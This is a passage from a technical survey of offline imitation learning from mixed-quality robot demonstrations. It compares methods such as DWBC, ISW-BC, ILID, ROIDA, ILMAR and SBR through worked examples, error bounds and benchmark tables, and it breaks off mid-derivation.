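With κ̂ = 0.5, the output for the good grip reaches the upper limit of 0.9, which gives it a pool weight of 10. The pool term improves, but the expert weights fall to 1.94, so the overall result is worse. In both cases DWBC stays below the expert's 95% even with unlimited data. A larger α would bring it closer, but only by reducing the pool's influence.

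With a flexible enough policy, this bias does harm only in states where the data contains both good and bad actions, as is also true of cloning all the data equally.

### DWBC's results

The published experiments cover 36 datasets. In the first group, Xu and colleagues again mixed some of ten expert trajectories with 1,000 random ones and used the remaining expert trajectories as the expert set. The scores are on the usual scale, averaged over five runs. The expert shares come from the transition counts.

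| Robot | Labelled expert trajectories | Hidden expert trajectories | κ | BC on the expert set | BC on the pool | DWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 7 | 3 | 0.12 | 74.8 | 3.1 | 87.2 |
| Hopper | 4 | 6 | 0.22 | 75.9 | 2.6 | 87.4 |
| Hopper | 1 | 9 | 0.29 | 24.2 | 2.3 | 86.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 7 | 3 | 0.003 | 24.8 | 2.2 | 43.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 6 | 0.006 | 6.1 | 2.2 | 21.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 9 | 0.009 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
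| Walker2d | 7 | 3 | 0.13 | 93.9 | 1.8 | 106.3 |
| Walker2d | 4 | 6 | 0.23 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 105.8 |
| Walker2d | 1 | 9 | 0.31 | 45.8 | 0.4 | 90.1 |
| Ant | 7 | 3 | 0.02 | 72.7 | 34.2 | 91.3 |
| Ant | 4 | 6 | 0.03 | 63.1 | 36.7 | 83.4 |
| Ant | 1 | 9 | 0.04 | 11.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 |

Hopper provides the clearest evidence that DWBC can find hidden expert data. As the expert set shrinks from seven trajectories to one, behavioural cloning on that set loses about 50 points, while DWBC loses almost nothing. On HalfCheetah, where random transitions outnumber expert ones by more than 100 to 1, DWBC's score falls almost to zero. On Ant, where the expert share is a few per cent, its score also drops sharply when only one trajectory is labelled.

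The second group uses data of many quality levels from a single source. Xu and colleagues counted the top 5% of trajectories by return as good, moved every second, fifth or tenth of these into the expert set, and left the rest in the pool. The third group mixes expert trajectories for a simulated hand with trajectories from weak cloned policies. The table shows the average over the twelve datasets in each group.

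| Data | BC, expert set | BC, pool | BCND | ORIL | DemoDICE | DWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and random | 48.4 | 10.1 | 6.9 | 27.3 | 39.5 | 69.4 |
| Many quality levels | 46.1 | 42.9 | 8.5 | 57.6 | 8.6 | 56.9 |
| Simulated hand | 43.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 15.0 | 52.8 |

DWBC beat both forms of cloning on 30 of the 36 datasets. On Ant with every second good trajectory labelled, it scored 79.1, compared with 70.4 for cloning the expert set and 76.1 for cloning the pool. Its worst loss was on the hand's door-opening task with 70 labelled trajectories, where it scored 5.2 and cloning the expert set scored 31.0, although the cloning score varied widely between runs. DWBC also lost on HalfCheetah with every fifth good trajectory labelled, scoring 29.0 compared with 36.8 for cloning the pool.

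ORIL did as well as DWBC on data of many quality levels, so avoiding reinforcement learning did not improve DWBC's results there, but it did shorten training. Half a million training steps took 8 hours 40 minutes with ORIL and 1 hour 44 minutes with DWBC, which was twice as long as with ordinary cloning.

DemoDICE's scores in the second group are suspiciously low. A problem with training seems a more likely cause than the method's penalty for moving away from the pool, which is the explanation Xu and colleagues give. A policy that stayed too close to the pool should have scored about as well as cloning the pool, but DemoDICE scored far below that. Liu and colleagues also obtained an average of 45 from DemoDICE on similar data.

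The experiments also don't show which part of DWBC produces its gains. Xu and colleagues did not test it without the log-probability input or with different values of α. They mention weight decay for DWBC's policy but not for the cloning baselines, and the experiments on ValueDICE showed that weight decay alone can greatly improve cloning when there is only one trajectory.

The extra input has a separate use in comparing policies. Xu and colleagues gave a trained discriminator the expert's transitions and the log-probabilities from nine policies. On each of three tasks, its average output ranked almost every pair of policies correctly. This could help an engineer choose between policies without running them on a robot.

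### ISW-BC: weighting by the density ratio

ISW-BC (importance-sampling-weighted behavioural cloning) aims for weights that would recover the expert's policy exactly with unlimited data. In 2023, Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, proposed a three-step procedure:

1. Add the expert set to the unlabelled data, so that the pool contains every labelled expert transition.
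2. Train an ordinary discriminator to distinguish the expert set from this combined pool.
3. Clone the combined pool with the weight w = c/(1 − c), which estimates d_E/d_U.

In the two-action example, these weights are 4.75 and 0.0625, the same ones 2IWIL obtains from confidence scores, and they bring the good grip's share back to the expert's 95%. DWBC uses different weights by design, and the difference would remain even with unlimited data.

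Like DemoDICE and unlike DWBC, ISW-BC needs no estimate of κ. Unlike DemoDICE, it has no value function and no penalty for moving away from the pool.

### Three error bounds

Li and colleagues set a bound for ISW-BC beside their two bounds for ordinary cloning. Let N_E be the number of expert trajectories and N_S the number of suboptimal ones, so that κ = N_E/(N_E + N_S) in the combined pool. Up to constants, the expected shortfall in return is at most:

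| Method | Bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|
| Cloning the expert set alone | \|S\|H² / N_E |
| Cloning everything equally | (1 − κ)(V_E − V_S) + \|S\|H² log(N_E + N_S) / (N_E + N_S) |
| ISW-BC | \|S\|H² / (N_E + N_S/μ) |

Cloning all the data causes a lasting bias, but it can still work better than cloning only the expert set if the suboptimal demonstrator is nearly as good as the expert.

In the third bound, the bias is gone and each suboptimal trajectory counts as 1/μ of an expert one. Here μ is the largest ratio, over all states and time steps, of how often the expert takes its action in a state to how often the suboptimal demonstrator takes the same action there. If the demonstrator rarely does what the expert does, μ is large and the demonstrator's data add little.

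The bound assumes an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. Suppose the expert in the two-action example always chose the good grip. The suboptimal demonstrator chooses it 5% of the time, so μ = 1/0.05 = 20, and the 500 suboptimal transitions count as 500/20 = 25 expert ones, which is the number of good grips they contain. ISW-BC can therefore benefit from the suboptimal demonstrator's good actions as well as the expert's.

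In a longer task, the worst-covered state determines μ. If the suboptimal demonstrator never reaches one of the expert's states, μ is infinite and the formula counts none of the demonstrator's data, even if that data covers every other state well. The theorem excludes this case.

### The pool helps only if the discriminator generalises

Li and colleagues also prove that if the discriminator treats every state-action pair separately, as a lookup table would, cloning the pool with the resulting weights gives exactly the same policy as cloning the expert set alone. A pair that does not appear in the expert set gets a discriminator output of zero, however good it is. Every other pair is weighted by its frequency in the expert set divided by its frequency in the pool.

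This is the most extreme form of the false-negative problem from ORIL. With unlimited data, the pool is also unnecessary because cloning the expert set would recover the expert. The pool therefore helps only when expert data are limited and the discriminator gives high outputs to good transitions that are similar but not identical to the expert's.

The third bound depends on this kind of generalisation. It assumes that each transition is described by numerical features and that a linear boundary in those features separates expert-like transitions from the rest. The learned boundary must also be close to the ideal one, even though training labels every pool transition as negative. The theorem applies to a version of the method that discards transitions whose weight falls below a threshold, and choosing that threshold requires knowledge engineers normally lack. Li and colleagues set the threshold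 to zero in their experiments, so the theorem does not fully cover the method they tested. They give no procedure for finding suitable features, but found that neural networks usually learn them.

Li and colleagues encourage generalisation with a penalty on the discriminator's gradient, which makes its output change smoothly between similar transitions. On Atari games, where the inputs are images, a separately trained discriminator performed worse, possibly because it learned irrelevant background details, so they built the discriminator on the image features the policy had learned.

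### ISW-BC's results

Li and colleagues used one expert trajectory and three kinds of additional data for each of four simulated robots. The table gives average scores as percentages of the expert's score.

| Additional data | BC, expert set | BC, everything | DemoDICE | DWBC | ISW-BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million transitions from an expert's training | 38 | 92 | 94 | 44 | 94 |
| 10 expert trajectories and 5 with random actions | 38 | 35 | 49 | 62 | 69 |
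| 10 expert trajectories and 10 random ones | 38 | 51 | 83 | 59 | 88 |

The training data in the first row contain a lot of expert-level behaviour, because the learner improved quickly. Cloning all of the data already works well, so better weights can improve the result only slightly.

The second row is a harder test. Li and colleagues took five expert trajectories and replaced the actions with random ones, so good and bad actions occur in the same states. In a version of their theorem for this kind of corruption, only the clean trajectories count, and there are 11 of them here, including the expert set. ISW-BC had the highest average, mainly because of its results on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On Hopper it returned 2,624, compared with 3,317 for DWBC, and on Ant it did slightly worse than both DWBC and cloning everything.

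The third row mixes equal numbers of expert and random trajectories, but these can contain different amounts of data. In the datasets built by Xu and colleagues, random trajectories for Hopper and Walker2d last about 20 steps, and expert trajectories last 1,000. If the same is true here, κ is about 0.98 for those two robots. On HalfCheetah, where every trajectory has the same length, κ is about 0.5. Cloning all the data there returned −14, compared with 8,697 for ISW-BC and 11,115 for the expert.

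These pools contain far more expert data than those in the RelaxDICE experiments. Cloning with essentially the same density-ratio weights scored below 3 on every Hopper pool in those experiments, where κ was between 0.08 and 0.39, while ISW-BC almost matched the expert on Hopper in the third test. The two studies also trained their discriminators differently, so κ may not be the only reason for the gap, but ISW-BC's own experiments do not show that it works when expert data are rare.

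DWBC's score of 44 in the first row is hard to explain from its formula. Even at the minimum weight, the pool would make up more than a third of the objective, and here the pool is good. Li and colleagues used the published code and found that its default settings worked well in their trials, but they rescaled the states, which may have affected training. DWBC's score, like ORIL's, depends heavily on who runs the method.

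On five Atari games, ISW-BC scored 50% with additional data from late in training, the same as cloning everything. When a quarter of the additional data had random actions, it scored 36%, compared with 27% for cloning everything and 32% for cloning the expert set. DWBC scored 7% and 16% in the two tests, but Li and colleagues had to adapt the method to images themselves.

The settings needed for Atari weaken the comparison. ISW-BC worked best with one hidden layer in its discriminator when the additional data was clean and three when it was noisy. Li and colleagues could not explain the difference. An engineer could find the right number only by testing policies in the games, which an offline method should avoid.

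Li and colleagues also capped the Atari weights at 5 and, with noisy data, kept them at or above 0.2. The lower limit brings back part of DWBC's bias. In the two-action example, it would raise the bad grip's weight from 0.0625 to 0.2, which would reduce the good grip's share from 95% to 86%.

A test on image classification removes the effects of moving between states, since each task has only one step. The expert set contained pictures in one style, such as paintings, and the additional data contained the same ten kinds of object in five other styles. Average accuracy was 85.2% for ISW-BC, 84.8% for DWBC, 84.1% for training on the expert set alone and 83.6% for training on all the data. Better weighting therefore helped slightly even without multiple steps.

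### When the pool is much larger than the expert set

In May 2026, *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* examined discriminators trained on very unequal amounts of data. If a pool has β times as many transitions as the expert set and the loss counts each transition once, the best output becomes

c = d_E / (d_E + β d_U)

With 10,000 expert transitions and a million in the pool, β is 100. The output then exceeds 0.5 only where a transition is more than 100 times as frequent in the expert data as in the pool, so almost everything looks non-expert, including good behaviour.

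This shift does not by itself harm ISW-BC. The weight c/(1 − c) becomes d_E/(β d_U), so every weight shrinks by the same factor, which makes no difference to cloning. Li and colleagues avoid the shift by averaging the loss over each dataset separately.

However, clipping can turn the shift into a bias. The 2026 study clips c to between 0.01 and 0.99, so no weight can fall below 0.0101. In the two-action example with β = 100, the good grip would have a weight of 0.0475. Clipping would raise the bad grip's weight from 0.000625 to 0.0101, reducing the good grip's share of the weighted data from 95% to 54%. DWBC would suffer even without clipping, because 1/(1 − c) is close to 1 for every transition when all the outputs are small.

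Limited expert data also make the estimated density ratios vary widely from one sample to another. The study's method, RAIL, addresses this by guiding the discriminator towards a rough estimate of the right answer. It clones one policy from the expert set and another from the pool, and fits a mixture of Gaussians to the states in each. Multiplying a policy's action probability by the corresponding state density gives an estimate of how common a transition is in that dataset. RAIL then penalises the squared difference between c and the value these estimates imply, gradually weakening the penalty during training.

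RAIL thus again has to estimate the two distributions separately, which is difficult, but it uses the estimates only as a guide. With 10,000 expert samples, adding the penalty to ISW-BC raised its scores on all four robots.

| Robot | ISW-BC | ISW-BC with RAIL's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 82.5 | 88.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Walker2d | 73.9 | 78.4 |
| Ant | 66.8 | 71.4 |

The gains average 4.4 points. The additional data included D4RL's medium-expert files, which are half expert behaviour, so although the expert set was small, the additional data was not almost entirely poor. In a separate comparison, the penalised discriminator also learned faster and more stably when the expert set was small.

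The same study found that poor data can help when a robot leaves the expert's path. In tests with strong random noise added to the states the policy observed, including data from random policies raised RAIL's score by 7 points on Hopper and 16 on HalfCheetah, even though the pool already contained better data. This may be because an action's weight matters only relative to those of other actions in the same state. In states the expert never visited, a poor action with a tiny weight may be the only one available to copy.

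### Cloning without a reward still depends on the discriminator

DWBC and ISW-BC use weighted cloning instead of maximising a learned reward, which limits the damage from discriminator errors. In ORIL, if the learned reward for a state is too high, reinforcement learning may train the policy to visit that state repeatedly. In weighted cloning, an overrated action becomes more likely only in the state where it was recorded and in similar states.

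The discriminator's errors still pass directly into the policy. If the discriminator memorises the expert set, ISW-BC ignores the pool and DWBC copies good and bad pool transitions almost equally. If it relies on an irrelevant feature such as lighting to identify expert data, both methods copy the wrong transitions.

Li and colleagues point out that ISW-BC's objective is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward log(d_E/d_U) and a discount factor of zero. The pseudo-reward is therefore still present, but each action is credited only for its own resemblance to the expert's behaviour, not for what follows it. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) argues that such weights waste good demonstrations in states the expert never visited, and proposes weighting actions by their estimated advantage instead.

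## ILID and ROIDA: valuing actions by where they lead

DWBC and ISW-BC score an action by how closely it resembles what the expert did. This works badly for actions that correct a mistake. An expert who rarely makes mistakes rarely demonstrates how to recover from them, so a good recovery resembles the expert's behaviour no more than another mistake does. ILID and ROIDA, two methods from 2024, also score an action by where it leads.

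### Two steps back to the expert's path

Suppose the expert always lowers the gripper onto the block from directly above. The learner drifts until the gripper is low and to one side, a state that never appears in the expert set. To recover, it has to raise the gripper and then move it over the block. The pool contains both of these steps, along with two bad ones.

Each step in the table has two scores, one for resemblance and one for outcome. The resemblance score is the density ratio d_E/d_U. The outcome score is 1 if the step reaches an expert state, is multiplied by 0.9 for each further step needed to reach one, and is 0 if no recorded route leads back to one.

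| Gripper position | Recorded action | Resemblance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, to one side | Raise the gripper | 0 | 0.9 |
| Low, to one side | Push the block off the table | 0 | 0 |
| Raised, to one side | Move across, above the block | 0 | 1 |
| Raised, to one side | Lower the gripper again | 0 | 0.81 |

ISW-BC gives all four steps a weight of zero, so it provides no guidance in either position. DWBC gives them all the same small weight, so its policy copies whatever is most common. If one in five recorded actions in each position is correct, the arm takes both correct steps only 4% of the time.

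A reward based on the same resemblance is also equally low for all four steps. Reinforcement learning can still pass credit back to them from the expert states that follow, but it must estimate long-run values from stored data. ILID instead searches the logs for routes that end in expert states.

### How ILID selects actions

ILID (offline imitation learning with imperfect demonstrations) is the method that Yue and colleagues propose. They assume that a robot in an unfamiliar state does better to return to a state the expert visited than to act at random. The method has four steps:

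1. Add the expert set to the pool and train a discriminator c(s) to separate the expert set from this combined pool, using states alone.
2. Mark every pool state where c(s) exceeds 0.2 as an expert state.
3. From each marked state, look back along the same trajectory and select up to K = 20 of the state-action pairs that came before it.
4. Clone the combined pool with ISW-BC's weights, and also clone the selected pairs whose own states are not expert states.

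The restriction in step 4 keeps the arm from learning poor actions in states where the expert has already shown what to do. If a clumsy operator moves the gripper away from the block and back, the move away also leads to an expert state, but the arm should not copy it. When Yue and colleagues removed the restriction, training became unstable and ineffective. Cloning the whole pool instead of the selected pairs also reduced performance.

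With unlimited data, c(s) exceeds 0.2 if the state is more than a quarter as common in the expert set as in the combined pool, which holds as long as the suboptimal demonstrator visits the state less than (4 − κ)/(1 − κ) times as often as the expert. This limit is 4 when κ = 0 and 4.6 when κ = 1/6, so hidden expert data make the test slightly more lenient and do not create false negatives. With few samples, however, if the discriminator memorises the expert set, ILID has no states from which to look back.

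In the two-action example, the expert visits the only state, so step 4 excludes every selected pair and ILID reduces to ISW-BC. The two methods differ only when the pool contains states that the expert set lacks.

### The error bound for returning to expert states

Yue and colleagues analyse a simpler case. Each action always has the same result, and the expert is optimal and always acts the same way in a given state. The extra data show how to move in one step from other starting states to those in the expert set. With N_E expert trajectories of H steps, N_S extra transitions and a reward of at most 1 per step, the expected shortfall in return is at most

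|S|H / (e(N_E + N_S)) + (δ + 1)·√(|S| / (e·N_E))

Here e is Euler's number, and δ is the largest difference in the expert's return between two starting states. The first term covers starting states missing from both datasets, and it vanishes as N_S grows. The second covers starting states from which the learner has to return to the expert's path, and it does not contain H.

The bound for cloning the expert set alone is |S|H/(e·N_E), which is 368 with 1,000 states, 1,000 steps and 1,000 expert trajectories. In the same setting, the bound with unlimited extra data is 6.7 when δ = 10. The advantage disappears if δ exceeds about 600, because returning to the wrong starting state can then greatly reduce performance.

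The policy in this analysis is also defined using the exact set of the expert's states, whereas ILID identifies them with a classifier and looks back 20 steps instead of one.

### ILID's results

Yue and colleagues tested ILID on 21 tasks. Each pool contained 1,000 low-quality trajectories. The expert set contained one trajectory for the walking robots and mazes, ten for the simulated hand and kitchen, and 25 for tasks with camera images. For the walking robots, the pool was entirely random behaviour (κ = 0). The scores below are averages over three runs.

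| Task | BC on the expert set | DWBC | ISW-BC | ILID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 16.7 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 68.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.4 | 0.9 | 12.6 | 32.4 |
| Walker2d | 7.1 | 46.1 | 39.8 | 58.4 |
| Ant | −15.6 | 23.4 | 27.1 | 62.7 |
| Hand, hammering | 4.5 | 14.6 | 3.8 | 51.0 |
| Large maze, four-legged robot | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 39.8 |
| Kitchen, four actions in order | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 29.9 |
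| Lifting, from images | 48.5 | 46.6 | 56.9 | 90.4 |

ILID had the highest score on every task except Hopper. Over all 21 tasks it averaged 50.2, compared with 18.0 for DWBC and 17.9 for ISW-BC. Because ILID without the selected pairs is ISW-BC, most of the 32-point gap between ILID and ISW-BC should come from those pairs.

As Yue and colleagues increased K from 1, performance rose and then levelled off. Values as high as 100 did little harm. Training took about 40 minutes, compared with 30 for ordinary cloning.

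### ROIDA: cloning combined with a learned reward

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data*, object that earlier methods need a pool with enough expert data in it. Even a poor trajectory shows how the robot moves from one state to another, so their method, ROIDA, clones only the best transitions but learns long-run values from all of them. Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2026), in *SynIL*, also criticize methods that delete bad trajectories for losing this information.

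ROIDA is not a reward-free method. It fits an explicit reward and trains its policy partly to maximise it. A discriminator with ORIL's corrected PU loss and κ̂ = 0.5 supplies the reward r = log(c/(1 − c)). Ghosh and colleagues clip c to between 0.1 and 0.9, which keeps r between −2.2 and 2.2. The policy then minimises

E_{D_E}[−log π(a|s)] + α E_{D_U}[−r · 1{r > 1} · log π(a|s)] − β E[Q(s, π(s))]

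The first term applies behavioural cloning to the expert set, and the second applies it to pool transitions with a reward above 1. The third steers the policy towards actions with high values under the critic, Q. Temporal-difference learning trains the critic by repeatedly moving Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), the current reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

In the gripper example, every step on the expert's path earns 2.2 and every step off it earns −2.2. Ghosh and colleagues set γ to 0.5, so an arm that needs k steps to return and then stays on the path has a value of −4.4 + 8.8 × 0.5^k. Moving across to the block is worth 0 and raising the gripper is worth −2.2, so the critic ranks both recovery steps above pushing the block away for good, which is worth −4.4. But when the path is ten steps away, returning is worth only 0.009 more than never returning, and estimation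 error could easily hide that difference. ROIDA's critic therefore gives useful guidance over a much shorter distance than ILID's 20-step search.

### Changing the number of expert trajectories in the pool

Ghosh and colleagues tested robustness to the pool's composition by keeping five expert trajectories in D_E and adding zero, three or five more to about 1,000 random ones. The scores are averages over five runs, and the expert shares come from the transition counts.

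| Robot | Hidden expert trajectories | κ | DemoDICE | DWBC | ROIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0 | 0 | 38.6 | 72.0 | 84.6 |
| Hopper | 3 | 0.12 | 51.0 | 74.6 | 86.7 |
| Hopper | 5 | 0.19 | 68.8 | 80.9 | 88.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 15.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.003 | 3.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 0.005 | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.7 |
| Walker2d | 0 | 0 | 105.1 | 106.5 | 108.7 |
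| Walker2d | 3 | 0.13 | 108.0 | 108.1 | 108.5 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 0.20 | 106.3 | 108.0 | 108.8 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 49.9 | 61.3 | 65.7 |
| Ant | 3 | 0.02 | 51.6 | 73.0 | 77.5 |
| Ant | 5 | 0.03 | 47.0 | 72.9 | 76.7 |

On Hopper, five hidden expert trajectories raise DemoDICE's score by 30 points, DWBC's by 9 and ROIDA's by 4. Without them, DemoDICE does much worse than cloning the expert set alone, which scores 67.2. This is consistent with DemoDICE staying close to the pool, although its usual penalty is too weak to explain such a large drop alone.

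The results on the other robots do not show the same robustness. ROIDA gains 9 points on HalfCheetah and 11 on Ant, about as much as DWBC. On Walker2d, cloning the expert set already scores 103. Results also vary between runs. On Hopper with no hidden expert data, the standard deviation is 37 points for DWBC and 16 for ROIDA, so the 13-point gap between them could be due to chance.

The evidence is stronger on the simulated hand, where the pools came from weak cloned policies. With no expert trajectories added to the pool, ROIDA scored 118 on hammering and 60 on moving a ball, compared with 82 and 35 for DWBC. Across eight tasks and three pools, ROIDA had the best score in 21 of 24 settings.

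It is less clear that temporal-difference learning produces these gains. When Ghosh and colleagues removed the weighted cloning of pool transitions and kept the critic, the Hopper score with κ = 0 fell from 84.6 to 41.7, well below the score from cloning the expert set. They did not report a test that kept the cloning and removed the critic. Much of ROIDA's advantage may therefore come from copying pool transitions that resemble the expert's, as earlier methods do.

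The reward also matters, since replacing it with the true one raised the Hopper average from 86.6 to 99.2. Lowering κ̂ from 0.5 to 0.3, which is closer to the true shares, raised the average from 86.6 to 89.9, but this change is well within the variation between runs.

### ILMAR: ranking actions against the current policy

*Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (December 2024) instead compares each recorded action with what the current policy would do in the same state. Its method, ILMAR, copies the recorded action if it seems better. A mediocre action can therefore help a weak policy early in training and lose its weight once the policy has improved.

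ILMAR's discriminator takes a state and two actions and estimates the probability that the first action is better. It is trained on the assumption that the expert's action is better than the policy's in expert states, and that recorded actions and the policy's actions are better than random ones in every state. A recorded action's weight is the estimated probability that it is better than the policy's action, or zero if that probability is 0.5 or less.

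ILMAR also adjusts the weights using a second training signal. It updates the policy with the current weights, measures how well the new policy predicts the actions in the expert set, and changes the discriminator so that the next update should improve those predictions.

The experiments used one expert trajectory and a pool of 400 expert trajectories mixed with 100, 400 or 1,600 from partly trained policies. The table gives average scores over four walking robots, including a humanoid, with κ counted in trajectories.

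| Method | κ = 0.8 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC on all data | 98.4 | 89.3 | 71.0 |
| DemoDICE | 98.8 | 84.5 | 70.0 |
| DWBC | 65.6 | 67.5 | 75.7 |
| ISW-BC | 97.5 | 96.4 | 77.3 |
| ILMAR | 99.0 | 97.5 | 93.2 |

All the methods except DWBC do well when most of the pool is expert data, and ILMAR's lead appears at κ = 0.2. It scores 87.8 there without the second signal and only 58.6 with that signal alone, so most of its lead comes from the ranking. Unlike the RelaxDICE experiments, this one separates the effect of the expert share from that of the amount of expert data, because the number of expert trajectories stays at 400.

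ILMAR's ranking only partly reflects outcomes. The discriminator does not take the next state as input, and the assumed order does not rank raising the gripper against pushing the block away. Both are recorded actions, so the discriminator learns to rank both above a random movement. Any preference between them has to come from generalisation, and experiments on pools with 400 expert trajectories do not test whether that works far from the expert's path.

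### Stitching trajectories together

ILID finds a route back to an expert state only if a single log contains the whole route. Suppose one operator raises the gripper and then stops, while another starts with it raised and moves it above the block, reaching an expert state. ILID selects the second operator's step but not the first's, because the first log never reaches an expert state.

*Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) joins such pieces with state-based behaviour retrieval (SBR). SBR finds pool states close to expert states and selects the steps that lead to them. It then treats the newly selected states as targets and repeats the search across all the logs. The policy clones the expert set and the selected steps, with less weight on steps from later rounds.

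To judge closeness, SBR trains a network to compress each state into a short code from which it can predict the next few codes. Two states are close if their codes are close. On the task of moving a ball with the simulated hand, SBR scored 69.9 with these codes, compared with 13.1 with raw states and 59.2 with codes trained only to reproduce the state.

The main experiments used five expert trajectories for the mazes and walking robots and 50 for the hand, plus 1,000 unlabelled trajectories in each case. The unlabelled maze data contained trips to random destinations, which suit stitching because parts of many trips lead towards the goal.

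| Task | BC on the expert set | DWBC | ILID | SBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 88.9 | 128 | 135 | 104 |
| Medium maze | 38.3 | 80.4 | 114 | 152 |
| Large maze | 1.5 | 161 | 12.0 | 83.6 |
| Hopper | 72.9 | 88.1 | 46.7 | 94.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 13.3 | 22.5 | 40.9 | 47.9 |
| Walker2d | 99.1 | 84.8 | 85.5 | 102 |
| Ant | 51.3 | 37.5 | 98.3 | 54.4 |
| Hand, pen | 68.6 | 75.6 | 45.2 | 95.6 |
| Hand, door | 5.3 | 0.4 | 8.3 | 25.6 |
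| Hand, hammer | 101 | 98.6 | 80.6 | 119 |
| Hand, moving a ball | 59.8 | 56.2 | 61.6 | 69.9 |

SBR had the best score on seven of the eleven tasks, including all four hand tasks. On Ant, cloning all the data scored 98.7 and SBR scored 54.4, so SBR left out much useful data.

ILID's large advantage over DWBC disappears in these tests. ILID averages 66 and DWBC averages 76, although the large maze accounts for the whole difference. On Hopper and two of the hand tasks, ILID also scores well below behaviour cloning on the expert set. The pools for the walking robots came from a partly trained policy instead of a random one, so those tests do not directly repeat the original experiments.

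Wang and colleagues also tested SBR on a real robot arm that poured tea, wiped a whiteboard and picked up a pepper. They used 20 expert demonstrations per task and a pool that included about 100 failed attempts, and they report that success improved by more than 23%.

### Mistaking other states for expert states

Wrongly identifying a state as an expert state is harmful because ILID can then select the 20 actions that led to it. If a gripper above the block looks the same on camera as one above an empty table, the policy learns routes to the wrong place. In SBR, each round of the search can build on an earlier mistake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly trained code leads to wrong selections, especially with images.

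The opposite error is to miss a real connection. Yue and colleagues state that ILID needs some overlap between the states in the expert set and those in the pool. Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* that exact overlap almost never occurs with continuous positions and angles. Their method, RISE, gives expert transitions a reward of 1 and all others 0, then runs offline reinforcement learning.

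Huang and colleagues found that the learned values were usually accurate near the data, but that the policy chose from too narrow a range of actions to make use of them. RISE widens this range by making the policy change smoothly between nearby states, or by also using actions recorded in similar states. They report that RISE did better than an earlier method that selects only the parts of trajectories that return to expert states.

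### Actions that worked by luck

ILID's theory assumes that an action always has the same result. If results vary, selecting successful routes favours actions that people tried often, even if those actions usually failed.

Suppose a knocked-over block can be set upright with a quick flick, which works 10% of the time, or a careful push, which works 90% of the time. The pool contains 900 flicks and 100 pushes. The look-back selects the 90 flicks and 90 pushes that succeeded, so the cloned policy chooses each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. This is better than the 18% success rate from cloning the whole pool, but always pushing would succeed 90% of the time.

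More data in the same proportions would not help, because half of the selected actions would still be flicks. Temporal-difference learning avoids this bias by averaging over failures as well as successes. With enough data, ROIDA's critic would give the push a much higher value, although its cloning terms could still move the policy toward other actions.

### Slow and dangerous routes

An action can lead back to the expert's path by a slow route. ILID partly guards against this, because it can add the same action to the selected data once for each expert state in the next 20 steps. If the arm returns in two steps and then stays on the path, ILID adds the first action 19 times. If the arm takes 18 steps to return, ILID adds the first action only three times. But if both logs reach only one expert state in those 20 steps, ILID adds each first action once and doesn't give the faster route more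 weight.

Neither ILID nor ROIDA measures what happens along the way. A route that swings the arm through a person's workspace counts as a success for ILID if it ends above the block. ROIDA gives a collision the same reward as a harmless detour, because clipping sets both to −2.2. A dangerous shortcut can therefore have a higher value than a safe route that takes longer.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could learn unsafe behaviour from non-expert data, but they consider the risk minimal because training is offline and engineers can first test the policy in a laboratory. Such tests can reveal a dangerous policy, but nothing in the method favours a safe one. *DexDICE* notes that safe behaviour and high performance often come from different demonstrators, so even the expert states may be a poor guide to safety.

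Engineers can also create recovery data instead of searching for it. *PGDG* (2026) generates recovery movements around expert demonstrations for two-armed robots and checks that they are physically possible. This could help when the pool contains no recoveries, but it requires a model of how the robot and the objects move.

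## LEOS-IL, ContraDICE and language critiques: adding information about quality

ILID and ROIDA start from demonstrations that someone has identified as good. With only a mixed pool, the learner needs other information, such as who gave each demonstration, examples of what to avoid, or comments on individual actions.

### Two explanations for the same pool

The formula for the pool, d_U = κ d_E + (1 − κ) d_S, does not change if d_E and d_S swap places and κ becomes 1 − κ. In the two-action example, the expert may have supplied a sixth of the data and gripped the block squarely 95% of the time, or supplied five sixths and gripped it by the corner 95% of the time. Both explanations predict 120 square grips and 480 corner grips in a pool of 600. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More data would make the estimates of the 20% and 80% shares more precise, but would not favour either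 explanation.

Even the division into two groups is uncertain here. The same pool could come from one person who always grips squarely and another who never does, with the second supplying four times as much data. In longer tasks, two demonstrators often visit different states, so a program may be able to separate their data, but it still cannot identify which group is the expert's.

### LEOS-IL: using the demonstrators' names

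Pan and colleagues propose LEOS-IL (latent expertise and optimality scoring based imitation learning) for pools that record who gave each demonstration. They model the data from demonstrator i as

d_i = α_i d_E + (1 − α_i) d_S

where α_i is that person's expertise, which nobody knows in advance. All demonstrators share the same d_E and d_S and differ only in the proportions.

Suppose operator A has an expertise of 0.3 and operator B an expertise of 0.1. In the two-action example, A grips squarely 32% of the time and B 14%. This difference links the square grip to one source of behaviour and the corner grip to the other. If A and B were equally skilled, knowing which of them gave a demonstration would add no information about its quality.

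LEOS-IL uses such differences by training a classifier to predict which demonstrator supplied each state-action pair. Let x be the optimality score, d_E/(d_E + d_S), which is high for pairs typical of the expert. By Bayes' rule,

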